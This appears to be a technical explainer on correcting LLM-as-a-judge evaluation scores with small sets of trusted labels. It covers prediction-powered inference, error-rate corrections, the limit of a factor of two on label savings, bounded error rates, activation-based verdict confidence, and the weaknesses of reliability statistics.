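Shared errors can also make a difference between two candidate models look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare the candidates on 100 questions, they produce 1,000 votes, but votes on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. In repeated samples of 100 questions from one category of RewardBench, a test that treated all the votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each question once.

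## Correcting judge scores with a small set of trusted labels

A small set of trusted labels can show how large a judge's error is, even when every judge on a panel shares that error and adding more judges can't remove it. The labels may come from experts or an answer key. Because they are expensive, researchers label a random sample of the answers and use it to correct the judge's verdicts on a much larger set.

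### Subtracting the average error

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts label 200 other answers, drawn at random from the same source, and find that 70% are right. The judge passes 82% of those 200, so its pass rate is 12 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate of the share of right answers in the large set is therefore 80 − 12 = 68%.

This method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) starts from it. The method corrects the average whatever caused the judge's errors, but the 12-point correction is estimated from only 200 answers. Suppose the judge accepted 134 of the 140 right answers and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. The corrected figure then has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.2 points for the 200 labels alone. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore reduce the standard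 error about as much as 50 more labels would.

A refined version averages the corrected figure (68%) with the plain result from the labels (70%), using weights that minimize the uncertainty. In this example, the corrected figure gets a weight of 64%, and the estimate is 68.7%. The judge's verdicts reduce the uncertainty as much as about 80 extra labels would.

### Correcting from error rates

Subtraction fails if the share of right answers changes. Suppose the same judge grades a weaker model that is right 40% of the time. It still accepts 96% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so it passes 68% of the total, and subtracting 12 points gives 56%. A second formula avoids this problem by using the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

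true share = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the weaker model, this gives the correct 40%. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to judges.

The formula divides by the gap between the two rates, which is close to zero when a judge performs near chance. The table compares two judges grading the same answers, 60% of which are right. The last row assumes that the error rates come from 200 labelled answers and that the observed share is known exactly.

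| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| False positive rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.525 |
| Observed share | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Corrected share | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Change if the observed share is off by 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| Standard error of the corrected share | 0.07 | 0.70 |

Judge B's corrected share is useless in practice. More verdicts would help estimate the observed share more precisely, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that only more labels can reduce the uncertainty in the error rates.

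Even Judge A doesn't help, because the 200 labels alone would give a standard error of 0.035, half the standard error after correction. A judge that is equally good at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones must be correct more than 85% of the time before this formula can beat the labels alone, even in the best case, where half the answers are right. None of the seven judges that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the paper's condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval.

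The correction can still remove bias. On Chatbot Arena it brought GPT-4.1-mini's average error close to zero for all six candidate models, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

### Why error rates don't carry over

Reusing a judge's error rates from an earlier test would save labels. This works if the judge accepts the same share of right answers in both tests, and the same share of wrong answers. But judges tend to accept a smaller share of right answers as questions get harder.

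Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers to easy questions but only 60% of right answers to hard ones, and accepts 20% of wrong answers to both kinds. If a candidate gets half of the hard questions right, the judge accepts 40% of its answers to them. Correcting that score with the rates from the easy questions gives (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 27%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 40%.

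Changing the candidate model can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high, because judges accept more of a strong model's wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong model's. If it accepts 90% of right answers from both, and the strong model is right 60% of the time, it passes 87% of the strong model's answers. Correcting that figure with the weak model's rates raises the estimate to 95%.

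Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences in real verdicts. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions in mathematics and biology. The table gives the gap between the true and false positive rates, where 0 means the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Subject | Judge | Gap on Gemma's answers | Gap on Qwen's answers |
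|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw verdicts showed it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both candidates with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result looked certain. Using separate error rates for each candidate made the intervals too wide to be useful. The refined form of subtraction, with separate labels for each candidate, correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

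A correction can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that a new version of a candidate may write in a different style, which can change how the judge's scores relate to quality. The paper proposes labelling some of the new answers and checking whether the corrected scores are still right on average. If they aren't, the developers need to recalibrate or stop reporting an accuracy figure.

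### The factor-of-two limit

Trusted labels matter most for new models that may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

The theorem assumes that verdicts and true scores are yes-or-no, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the method doesn't model individual questions. "No more accurate" means the judge agrees with the true scores on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the candidate is right.

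The value of the verdicts depends on their correlation with the true scores, ρ. At best they multiply the effective number of labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

and the theorem shows that under these assumptions ρ² can't exceed 1/2.

To see why, suppose a candidate gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones. The judge is then also correct on 900, but half of the 200 answers it rejects are right. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and using the verdicts is like having 1.8 times as many labels. If the candidate and the judge were both 99% accurate, with the same kind of errors, the factor would be 1.98. A judge that makes as many errors as the candidate can't identify the candidate's wrong answers well enough to do better.

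The limit is higher for a better judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the candidate could make a set of trusted labels as useful as one up to four times its size. Judges can therefore greatly reduce the number of trusted labels needed when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the candidate is weak.

A judge can be more accurate at grading answers than at answering the questions itself. Suppose a judge and a candidate each solve 60% of free-text questions, independently of each other, and the judge marks the candidate correct when their answers match. The judge's verdicts then agree with the true scores 76% of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply. But adding those verdicts to the trusted labels is still only as useful as having 1.6 times as many labels.

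In practice, judges usually save fewer labels than the limit allows. On MMLU, the factor stayed below two, often far below, except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some candidates but never reached it. Earlier studies rarely gained more than the equivalent of 50% extra labels. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, to slightly above two for one candidate that was five points less accurate than the judge.

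Judging works particularly badly when the candidate is right wherever the judge is right, and on other questions as well. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its answers are used to grade two candidates. One candidate gets the same 80 right plus 10 more, and the other gets the same 80 plus 15 more. They score 90 and 85, so the better candidate gets the lower score. In this case, adding the judge's verdicts to the trusted labels helps at most as much as having 12.5% more trusted labels.

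The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct answer only 60% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong one at random. It ranked the models on MMLU almost perfectly.

### Bounds on the error rates

With few labels, a judge's measured error rates can be far from the true ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each error rate instead of a single value. Its method looks for the failure rate and judge error rates that together best explain all the labels and verdicts, while keeping the error rates within their ranges.

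The method still needs trusted labels, because the ranges come from the same small labelled set. If the judge flagged 16 of 20 labelled failures, for example, the method would allow detection rates from roughly 0.67 to 0.87. More labels make the ranges narrower.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this correction reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other corrections. Correcting verdicts separately according to the judge's confidence raised the reduction to about 30% when labels were scarcest. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so these reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more labels.

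The method accepts some bias to reduce random variation, so the theorem on unbiased methods doesn't cover it. If the ranges are wrong, the bias can remain no matter how many verdicts the judge adds. When failures are rare, a wrong range for false alarms distorts the estimate most. At a failure rate of 5%, an error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the detection rate.

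### Which verdicts are wrong

Correcting the average score doesn't correct any single verdict. In the opening example, 30 of the 164 labelled answers that the judge accepted were wrong, so an accepted answer has about an 18% chance of being wrong. Correcting the estimate from 80% to 68% doesn't change that chance. The correction is therefore useful for measuring a model, but not for choosing which answer to show a user.

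In *VERA*, Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026) use a judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally before it gives a verdict, to try to predict which of its verdicts are right. For each possible verdict, they use labelled examples to subtract the average activations when that verdict was wrong from the average when it was right. A new verdict gets a high score if its activations point in the direction of this difference.

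Here the AUC measures how well a score separates the judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones, rather than right answers from wrong answers. For two Qwen3 models with no training as judges, VERA's AUC was 0.81 and 0.83 on a private auditing task, compared with 0.59 and 0.63 for the probability the judge gave its own verdict. On MT-Bench, VERA's AUC was 0.71 and 0.74, compared with 0.64 and 0.71. After the models were trained as judges, the probability's AUC was within 0.014 of VERA's in every test.

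The smaller model's VERA score had an AUC of only 0.62 on JudgeBench, where reliable warnings would be most useful. Building the score from labelled JudgeBench examples raised the AUC to 0.63, but that figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same labels to choose the best layer of the network. A judge that can't work out the answer may have little internal sign that its verdict is wrong. Developers could still have people review low-scoring verdicts, but they would miss many errors on such questions.

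### Reliability statistics without trusted labels

Some researchers assess judges without trusted labels, using reliability statistics from educational testing. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) shows that these statistics may reflect the graded answers more than the judge.

Zhu built 210 short science answers, each with a ten-point checklist and a known correct verdict for every point. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of them and was wrong on 4.7% of the points. Zhu then computed KR-20, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist separate stronger answers from weaker ones. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so by this measure a perfect judge would have looked about as reliable as Haiku.

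The near-match is partly luck, because Haiku's errors tended to occur together, which raised its score. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Two other statistics look like estimates of how often a judge makes the right pass-or-fail decision, but they also scored a perfect judge well below the maximum, giving it 0.54 and 0.78 at a pass mark of five points.

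Rewording the prompt can show, without labels, how much the verdicts depend on the wording, but not whether they are right. By comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones, Zhu found that Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite first.
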